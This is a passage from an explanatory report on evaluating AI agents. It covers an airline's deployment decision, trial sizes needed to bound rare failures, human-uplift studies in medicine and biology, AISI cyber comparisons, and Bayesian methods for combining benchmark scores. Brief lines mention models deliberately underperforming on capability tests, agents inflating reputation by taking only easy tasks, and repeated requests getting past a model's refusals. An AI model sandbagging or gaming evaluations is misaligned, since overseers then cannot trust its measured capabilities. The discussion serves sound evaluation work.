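Suppose an agent that clears the threshold would save the airline $1 million, and one that misses it would cost $3 million (these figures, like the others in this example, are invented). Deploying now has an expected payoff of 0.19 × $1 million − 0.81 × $3 million, or −$2.24 million, so the airline should decline. A perfect test would let it deploy only in the 19% of cases where the agent clears the threshold, for an average gain of $190,000, so no test is worth more than that.

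A real trial can give the wrong result. Suppose an agent that clears the threshold has a 90% chance of a good result, and one that misses it has a 5% chance. A good result raises the probability that the agent clears the threshold from 19% to 81%, which is above the 75% the airline needs, so the airline would deploy the agent. The trial's value is 0.19 × 0.90 × $1 million − 0.81 × 0.05 × $3 million, or $49,500. If the trial costs $20,000, including the delay and any harm to passengers who take part, the airline should run it.

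A slightly less accurate trial would be worthless, because the airline would decline to deploy the agent whatever the result. Suppose an agent that misses the threshold had a 9% chance of a good result instead of 5%. A good result would then raise the probability that the agent clears the threshold to only 70%. Such a result is ten times as likely from an agent that clears the threshold as from one that misses it. That ratio was enough to justify deployment when the airline started from 50%, but starting from 19%, it needs a ratio of about 13.

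### Choosing what to test and approving it

A coding score can be good enough to decide which agents to test first, because a mistake there only wastes a trial. On the same forecast, an agent with an average coding score has about a 0.3% chance of clearing the threshold. Even a perfect test of that agent would be worth only about $3,000, compared with $190,000 for the supplier's high-scoring agent, so the airline should test the supplier's agent first.

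The airline might also test several strong coders. If five agents each had a 19% chance of meeting the threshold and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would meet it would be 1 − 0.81⁵, or 65%. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, which lowers that chance, so the airline should choose candidates built on different models.

Approving an agent for unsupervised use needs much stronger evidence, since a mistake could cost $3 million. It also needs separate evidence about severe failures, because they would not be visible in the share of requests resolved.

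### Failures too rare for an average to reveal

If an agent causes a severe failure in a share p of conversations, its chance of getting through n independent conversations without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance falls to 5% when

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298$$

It takes about 300 conversations without a severe failure to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that an agent with a rate of 1% or more would produce such a record at most one time in twenty. For any other limit, the number of conversations needed is about 3 divided by the limit. The airline's limit of one failure in ten thousand conversations therefore requires about 30,000 conversations without a severe failure.

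An agent has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, it would get through 300 conversations without a failure only 22% of the time, and at 0.1%, 74% of the time. To allow one failure and still rule out a rate above 1%, the airline needs about 470 conversations.

The conversations must also be independent and resemble those the agent will have in use. Suppose the airline writes ten scripts and runs each 30 times, and the agent always handles a given script the same way. The airline then has only ten independent trials, which can at best rule out failure rates above about 26%. Testing with ordinary passengers also shows little about how the agent will handle fraudsters, who look for whatever makes it fail and then repeat it.

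An average score in another domain can't replace these trials. The coding tasks on which the agent scored 97% didn't include charging a card. Even 30,000 coding tasks without a disaster would put an upper limit only on the rate of disasters in coding. To apply that limit to refunds, the airline would have to assume that the agent is at least as safe with them. Li and colleagues found only weak agreement among agent safety benchmarks, which gives little support for that assumption.

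Reference systems can't easily fill this gap. To learn whether failure rates around one in ten thousand are correlated across two domains, an evaluator would need tens of thousands of runs from every reference system in both. Testing the agent directly would take fewer runs. The airline can avoid the problem altogether for some failures, for example by having its booking software reject any refund larger than the fare paid.

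### When people are part of the target

The cheapest way to run thousands of conversations is to have a language model play the passenger, as τ-bench does. But simulated users can behave very differently from real ones, as the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* found (Bean, Payne et al., *Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

In the study, 1,298 adults in the UK received medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache during an evening out. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that led to their choice. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and ran conversations in which another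 language model played the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

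Much of the models' knowledge never reached people's final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with real people, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person supplied more later in only seven of those. Even when the models mentioned a relevant condition, many people left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct, so people had to choose among them without knowing which to trust.

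The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

Scores on medical exam questions were a poor guide to which medical problems would cause trouble for users. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios, and compared the scores with users' results for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer. The study included only three models, which is too few to test whether better models help people more.

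Simulated patients were little better as a guide. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people varied. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people.

The airline's case differs because its agent will issue the refund itself, so a passenger can't ignore its good advice. But passengers will still leave out facts that the agent needs, and a simulated passenger may state them too readily. The airline should therefore include real people in its trial, even if simulations make up most of it.

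The study is limited because its participants weren't actually ill and its models date from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether users would benefit or the gap would only widen.

### When the work is physical

In laboratory biology, using a model's advice also requires manual work. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI models now outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended science questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Governments and developers worry that such models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses.

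Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, with their safety classifiers switched off. The researchers chose these models for their performance on biology benchmarks.

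The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The table compares the results with what people had expected.

| Share completing the core sequence | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

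In both sets of expectations, the success rate with models was more than twice the rate without them. In the trial, the group with models did slightly worse, although a difference of one person means very little.

With only nine successes, the trial couldn't show that the models were useless. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The interval for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, is consistent with anything from some harm to more than double the success rate. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so the models may have helped people get further without helping them finish.

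Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't recognise wrong answers or ask the right follow-up questions. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

But the models' advice was also part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the trial's transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. The biology scores may therefore have overestimated both how well the models would answer novices' questions and how well novices could use the answers.

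A novice using a model may score lower than the model alone, even on a written test. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Part of the gap between the novices and the models alone may be because the novices used older models.

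Newer models could give a different result in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those in the trial. People using newer models might do much better if wrong advice was the main obstacle, but only slightly better if the main obstacle was manual skill. No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

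Other evidence on laboratory work is mixed. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested five agents in *LabBench*, which uses records from real laboratories to see whether an agent can choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Their skill at interpreting results was therefore a poor guide to their skill at choosing experiments. The scores may understate performance on ordinary laboratory work because the researchers revised tasks that an AI solver passed too easily. The test also had only 20 tasks.

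*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap in work with atomic-force microscopes, where answering questions about the subject didn't reliably translate into competence in the laboratory.

The biology trial was expensive, but forecasts of risk suggest that repeating it could be worthwhile. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future trial result in which models made novices five times as successful with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A government might well change its policy after such a result. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they learned the 2025 results, but they saw one another's forecasts at the same time, so the trial may not fully explain the convergence.

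### High and low scores for a dangerous capability

In July 2026, AISI found that the best recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber abilities. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, states that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn", so a reader can't use it to say how far behind these models are in biology.

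The gap varied even within cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also couldn't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked cyber skills or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

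Developers have often responded to this uncertainty with precautions. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. In February 2026, OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card.

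The decision rule explains why a developer might act before it has direct evidence. If safeguards cost a thousandth as much as the harm they would prevent, they are worth adding when the probability of that harm is above 0.1%. A trial with 153 people can't bring the probability below that threshold, so its result wouldn't change the decision to add them. It could still affect other decisions, such as whether to spend far more on stronger safeguards.

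A low score on a written biology test can be stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. Of the models that could do this, 95% would score high on the test, but so would 60% of those that couldn't. A high score then raises the probability only to 40%, while a low score reduces it to 5%. The high score changes the estimate less because many models can answer the questions without being able to guide the work.

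A team can conclude from a high score that a model is dangerous only if it assumes the tested ability is enough to cause harm. In biology, that means assuming novices could get the right advice from the model and carry it out. In AISI's simulated attacks, nobody defended the network, so a completed attack is evidence of danger to a well-defended company only if defenders wouldn't have stopped it. Without such an assumption, a high score means only that the team can't rule out the danger.

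The team can conclude from a low score that a model is safe only if it assumes that the tested ability is necessary for harm and that the test brought out everything the model can do. The second assumption can fail if the model refuses to answer, runs in a poor scaffold or deliberately underperforms. If these problems made 30% of capable models score low instead of 5%, a model with a low score would have a 24% chance of being dangerous.

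In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, but repeating the request a few times got round the refusals. AISI also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it didn't try to optimise their performance.

### Credentials for particular kinds of work

Buyers could avoid some of these inferences if agents came with evidence of how they perform on particular kinds of work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose this in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework for deciding which tasks to give an agent and how much freedom to allow it. They define reputation as an agent's public record and trust as a private threshold that depends on the task, so an agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of what a high-stakes task requires.

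An agent can also easily inflate a single reputation score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the score with a portfolio of digitally signed credentials, each certifying a specific skill, such as translating legal documents. A buyer would search for agents with the relevant credential from an issuer it trusts.

For the airline, a useful credential would list how many refund conversations an agent had handled, how many it had resolved and how many severe failures had occurred. It should also identify the model and scaffold, since changing either could make the record irrelevant. A record of 300 conversations without a severe failure might justify letting the agent issue small refunds under supervision, but it would be far too short to show that the agent meets the airline's limit of one failure in ten thousand.

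The framework also adjusts an agent's permissions to the stakes. Less trusted agents would have human oversight and limits on the value of their transactions, while agents with a strong record could work more freely. For sensitive, high-stakes tasks, an agent would get access only for the duration of the task and might need a person's approval.

As in the back-office example, human oversight lowers the probability of success that an agent needs. Suppose a clerk approves every refund, so that a good agent saves only $100,000 and a poor one costs only $20,000. The agent's 19% probability of success is then just above the 17% the airline needs. The expected gain is only $2,800, so the $20,000 trial is still the better choice if the airline can run it. If it can't, the clerk's decisions would at least start a record of how the agent performs in customer service.

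The proposal has no experimental results yet, and buyers would still have to infer some of an agent's performance from its credentials. If an agent earned its refund credential at a hotel chain, the airline would have to judge how closely hotel refunds resemble its own. A credential's reliability also depends on who issues it, as the fake reviews in the blockchain registries show.

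## Combining a few direct tests with the source score

The airline can test the agent on a few real requests and combine the results with its forecast from the coding score, which gives a better estimate than either one alone. Suppose the agent resolves nine of 20 requests. Twenty requests are too few to rely on alone, because an agent with a true success rate of 45% would resolve anywhere from five to 13 of them about 96% of the time.

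### A forecast as a number of trials

A beta distribution describes uncertainty about a success rate with two numbers, a and b, which work like counts of imagined successes and failures. If m is the forecast and s is its standard deviation, then

$$m=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad a+b=\frac{m(1-m)}{s^2}-1$$

The total a + b is how many direct trials the forecast is worth.

The regression forecast for the supplier's agent was 78.6%. Suppose the airline then checks how the supplier prepared the agent and revises the forecast to 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The revised forecast is equivalent to 0.7 × 0.3/0.15² − 1, or 8.3, test results, of which 5.8 are successes and 2.5 are failures. The airline therefore learns about as much from all 500 coding problems as it would from testing the agent on eight customer-service requests.

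The airline adds the trial's 9 successes and 11 failures to the imagined counts. The totals become 14.8 and 13.5, so the new estimate is 14.8/28.3, or 52%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The trial alone would have given 45%, give or take 11 points.

| Standard deviation of the 70% forecast | Worth in direct trials | Estimate after 9 successes in 20 | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
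| 5 points | 83 | 65% | 5 points |
| 10 points | 20 | 58% | 8 points |
| 15 points | 8 | 52% | 9 points |
| 20 points | 4 | 49% | 10 points |

Halving a forecast's standard deviation makes it equivalent to roughly four times as many trials. The original regression forecast, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, would have been equivalent to 30 trials, or about ten if the airline didn't know how hard its own requests were.

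The forecast matters less as the trial grows. In the 15-point case, it gets 29% of the weight after 20 requests, 8% after 100 and 3% after 300. An airline that plans to test 300 requests anyway can almost ignore the coding score when it estimates the success rate.

Before the trial, the agent had a 17% chance of meeting the airline's threshold of 85%. After nine successes in 20, that chance is below one in ten thousand, so the airline can reject the agent without running a larger trial. If the agent had resolved 17 of the 20, exactly 85%, the combined estimate would be 81% and the chance of meeting the threshold about 30%. The airline requires a 75% chance, so it would have to keep testing.

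The imagined counts also prevent absurd results from small trials. If the agent resolved all 20 requests, the usual formula would give a success rate of 100% with a standard error of zero, whereas the beta distribution gives 91%, give or take 5 percentage points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such Bayesian intervals for small test sets, where the usual intervals can be badly wrong.

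### When the forecast and the trial disagree

The airline could be too confident in its forecast. If it forecast a 70% success rate, give or take 5 points, it would expect about 14 successes in 20, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Nine successes would be surprising, but they would lower the estimate only to 65%.

One protection is to start with two forecasts and use the trial results to adjust the weight on each. Suppose the airline gives half the weight to the confident forecast and half to one that treats every success rate as equally likely. Nine successes are 2.6 times as likely under the second forecast, so the weight on the confident one falls from 50% to 28%, and the estimate is 51% instead of 65%. With 14 successes, that weight would have risen to 78%.

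Medical researchers call this a robust mixture prior and use it to add results from earlier studies to a new clinical trial. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 trials that borrowed information, 23 of them from outside the trial. Only five of those 23 used a robust mixture alone. The most common method, used in nine, was to discount the outside results by a fixed amount, even if the new results conflicted with them. Few of the researchers who used a fixed discount explained how they chose it. One exception was the team running a trial of HIV treatment in children, who asked 13 experienced paediatricians to set the discount in advance.

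The airline should write down its forecast and range before it runs the first request. Otherwise, in the table above, it could see the nine successes and then get any estimate from 49% to 65% by changing the standard deviation of its forecast. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance from the American drug regulator, likewise tells companies to specify and justify the prior distribution in the trial's protocol.

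### What source scores have been worth in practice

A competition at NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, tests forecasts of this kind. According to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, each entry predicts how an AI system will do on tasks from a benchmark kept out of the public training data. The entry predicts first with no results from that benchmark, then with 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the system's results. Its score is based on its predictions for separate tasks.

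In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an entry that uses almost only the beta calculation. Its starting forecast is the system's average success rate on public benchmarks. They tried different weights for this forecast on 79 system-benchmark pairs and measured the average Brier score across the six sample sizes.

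| Worth of the starting forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 trials | 0.208 |
| 1 trial | 0.202 |
| 2 trials | 0.200 |
| 8 trials | 0.209 |
| 32 trials | 0.229 |

The best value was two trials, and even that may overstate what the source scores contributed. When Ergun and colleagues replaced every starting forecast with 50%, still counted as two trials, the forecasts scored very slightly better. Almost all the improvement over always guessing 50%, which scores 0.25, came from the direct results.

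This was a weak test of source scores, though. For 46 of the 79 pairs, the system had no usable record, so the forecast was the average over all systems. The forecast also wasn't adjusted for how hard the target benchmark was. The airline's forecast should be more informative if it is based on agents that other people have tested on customer service. But these results are a good reason not to assume that a high average on public benchmarks is as informative as dozens of trials.

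Borrowing has worked better between closely related topics. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimated the accuracy of four small language models on individual topics within a benchmark. For each topic, they combined the model's score on a few questions with a forecast that drew on its results in other topics. The weight on the forecast was

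$$w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+A}$$

where σ² is the variance of the direct score due to chance and A is the average squared error of the forecasts, after subtracting the part due to chance in the direct scores. The forecast therefore counts for more when there are few questions and for less when past forecasts have been poor.

On multiple-choice tests, the combined estimates had an average squared error about 30% lower than the direct scores and 20% lower than the forecasts. On written answers in BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, the forecasts had a squared error almost 20 times that of the direct scores. The combined estimates did slightly worse there than the direct scores alone, even though the formula gave the forecasts little weight.

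A buyer with a limited budget may also have to choose between testing the new agent and collecting results from more reference systems. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of newly released models from older models' results and one, five or ten of the new model's own scores. A few scores from the new model improved the predictions more than adding older models did. This suggests the airline should spend its money on testing the agent it is thinking of buying, although the paper used scores from whole benchmarks, not from a sample of target tasks.

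### Borrowing results from another skill

A simpler method skips the forecast and adds the source results directly to the target results at a discount. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied this for platforms that have to choose an agent for each incoming task. With one source skill and one target skill, their estimate is

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{n_T\,p_T+\beta\,n_S\,p_S}{n_T+\beta\,n_S}$$

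Here n_T and n_S are the numbers of target and source tasks, p_T and p_S are the success rates on them, and β is the weight of a source task relative to a target task. If β is 0.1, ten coding tasks count as much as one customer-service request.

Suppose an agent has succeeded in 90 of 100 source tasks and two of five target tasks. The table gives the estimate for several values of β, and the estimate if the agent has no target results. The last column adds ten imagined target tasks with a success rate of 65%, the average for the reference agents in the earlier example.

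| β | Five target tasks | No target tasks | No target tasks, with ten imagined ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | No estimate | 65% |
| 0.01 | 48% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 90% | 78% |
| 1 | 88% | 90% | 88% |

With no target tasks, the estimate is just the source score, 90%, for every β above zero, because β cancels out of the numerator and denominator. An evaluator who set β to 0.01 because the skills had little in common would get the same estimate as one who treated the skills as identical. The number of source tasks also cancels out, so one success on a single coding task would give an estimate of 100%.

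The imagined tasks fix this by pulling the estimate towards the population average. The estimate now stays near 65% when the skills are weakly related, and the result of a single source task barely changes it.

The formula has two other weaknesses that the imagined tasks don't fix. First, it treats a success in coding as a discounted success in customer service, even if customer service is much harder for every agent. Second, the source score's influence grows without limit as coding tasks are added. With 1,000 coding tasks, a β of 0.1 gives them the weight of 100 customer-service requests, and the estimate after five real requests rises from 73% to 88%. The extra coding tasks don't give the airline that much information about refunds. The beta forecast avoids this second problem because most of its 15-point uncertainty would remain even if the coding score were perfectly precise.

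### When borrowing helped

Xia and Wang ran simulations with 12 agents and four skills to find out when borrowing from related skills leads to better choices. They measured the average gap between the true ability of the agent chosen for a skill and that of the best agent. Borrowing reduced this gap from 0.176 to 0.107 when the agents differed widely, the related skills were perfectly correlated, and each agent had only one result per skill. With more direct results, the advantage disappeared. When the agents were similar, a single overall score for each was good enough.

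Borrowing between uncorrelated skills made the choices slightly worse. Setting the weight in proportion to the measured correlation, and to zero when the correlation was negative, avoided that loss. A β of about 0.1 gave nearly all the available benefit in the main simulation, but that figure depends on the simulated agents and isn't a recommendation for coding and customer service.

For a real example, they analysed published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use everyday apps such as a phone, a music player and a payment service. The 14 agents combined four scaffolds with four models from the GPT-4 period. Choosing the best agent for each app instead of the single best agent overall raised the average score from 0.743 to 0.784, and the success rate from 48.8% to 54.2%. On a harder set of tasks, the score rose by only 0.010.

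That small gain came from choosing a different agent for each app, not from using results on one app to estimate performance on another. Each agent already had about 24 results per app, so there was little need for such estimates. The same results were used both to choose the agents and to measure the gain, so part of it is probably luck, the same kind that inflates the best of twenty scores. AppWorld supports keeping separate scores for separate skills, but it doesn't show that pooling them helps real agents.

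Reputation borrowed from another domain can be gamed, so Xia and Wang's rule is not to borrow it for an agent with no direct results in the target domain. Under this rule, the airline would try at least a few requests before combining the results with the source score.

### Choosing the target tasks

The airline should draw its trial requests at random from a recent period and include the awkward ones. If it picks them by hand, it will tend to pick ones that are easy to describe and grade.

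The mix of request types matters as much as the individual requests. Suppose 60% of passengers want to rebook, 30% want a refund and 10% have a complaint, and the agent resolves 90%, 60% and 30% of these requests, respectively. Its true success rate is 75%. A trial with equal numbers of each type would give an estimate of 60%, unless the airline weighted the results by how common each type is. Equal numbers are still useful when the airline wants to know specifically how the agent handles complaints.

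People's grading time may limit the size of the trial more than the cost of running the agent. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes methods for evaluators who have automatic grades for everything and reliable grades for a sample. Suppose a language model grades 1,000 trial conversations and passes 80% of them. People then regrade a random 100 and pass 76%, where the model had passed 82%. The model's pass rate is about 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the full trial is 74%. The correction is also subject to chance error, which shrinks as people grade more conversations.

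If the airline cares about consistency, it should run each request several times, but repeated runs are a poor way to estimate the average success rate. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that repeating maths problems reduces the noise on each one without adding independent problems. Suppose an agent's average success rate is 70%, and its chance of success varies between requests with a standard deviation of 30 points.

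| Trial | Total runs | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 requests, once each | 20 | 10.2 points |
| 20 requests, five times each | 100 | 7.5 points |
| 100 requests, once each | 100 | 4.6 points |

Running 20 requests five times each gives about as much information as 37 single trials, so the airline would be far too confident if it added all 100 results to its beta counts. AIMS avoids a related mistake by keeping all runs of a task together, so that no task appears in both the evidence and the final test.

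Repeated runs become valuable when the airline wants to know how often the agent would handle the same request correctly every time. Tironi, Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate this from a few runs per task. They also use beta distributions, but to describe how the chance of success varies from one task to another. For a single beta distribution, the chance that all k runs of a random task succeed is

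$$\text{pass}^k=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{a+i}{a+b+i}$$

For the agent in the table above, a is 0.93 and b is 0.40, so the chance that eight runs all succeed is 36%. If every request had the same 70% chance of success, that chance would be 6% (0.7⁸).

Tironi and colleagues tested the method on maths and science questions with 80 recorded runs each. They used five runs per question to estimate results over 60 runs, including the chance that all 60 would succeed. Treating each observed success rate as the true one gave average errors of 13 to 15 points across the three datasets, and the method reduced these to between 1 and 7. Counting directly was more accurate once there were at least as many runs as the measure required. For the airline's estimate of the chance of eight successes in a row, the fitted distribution is therefore the better choice with five runs per request, and direct counting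 is better with eight or more. The study didn't include conversations, where the results could differ.

The airline needs a separate record and starting forecast for each dimension. For every run, it can note whether the agent resolved the request, what confidence it stated, whether it broke a rule and whether it caused serious harm. The 70% forecast applies only to resolving the request. For severe failures, the airline should set β to zero until someone shows that the failure rates in coding and customer service are related.

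### Learning from the forecast's mistakes

After the trial, the airline should compare the result with the forecast it wrote down. One comparison says little, but a series of them gives the range for future forecasts a factual basis. Suppose the airline has made forecasts for ten agents and tried each on 20 requests, and that the square root of the average squared miss is 18 points. Chance in a trial of 20 requests accounts for about 10 of those points. Squared errors add, so the forecasts themselves have a typical error of

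$$\sqrt{18^2-10^2}\approx 15\text{ points}$$

The next forecast is then worth about eight direct trials. If later forecasts miss by less, the airline can give them more weight and run shorter trials. If most forecasts are too high, it should lower the next one by the average difference between forecast and result. Ten agents give only a rough figure, and the airline should include those it rejected after the trial, because the agents it kept are the ones whose trials went well.

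Buyers could learn faster if they shared such comparisons. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that public rankings of agents should measure how well their scores predict performance elsewhere. It acknowledges that measuring this costs more than averaging benchmark results and could leave evaluation to a few rich institutions. An airline that has already paid for a trial could contribute at little extra cost by publishing its forecast, the result, and the model and scaffold it tested.
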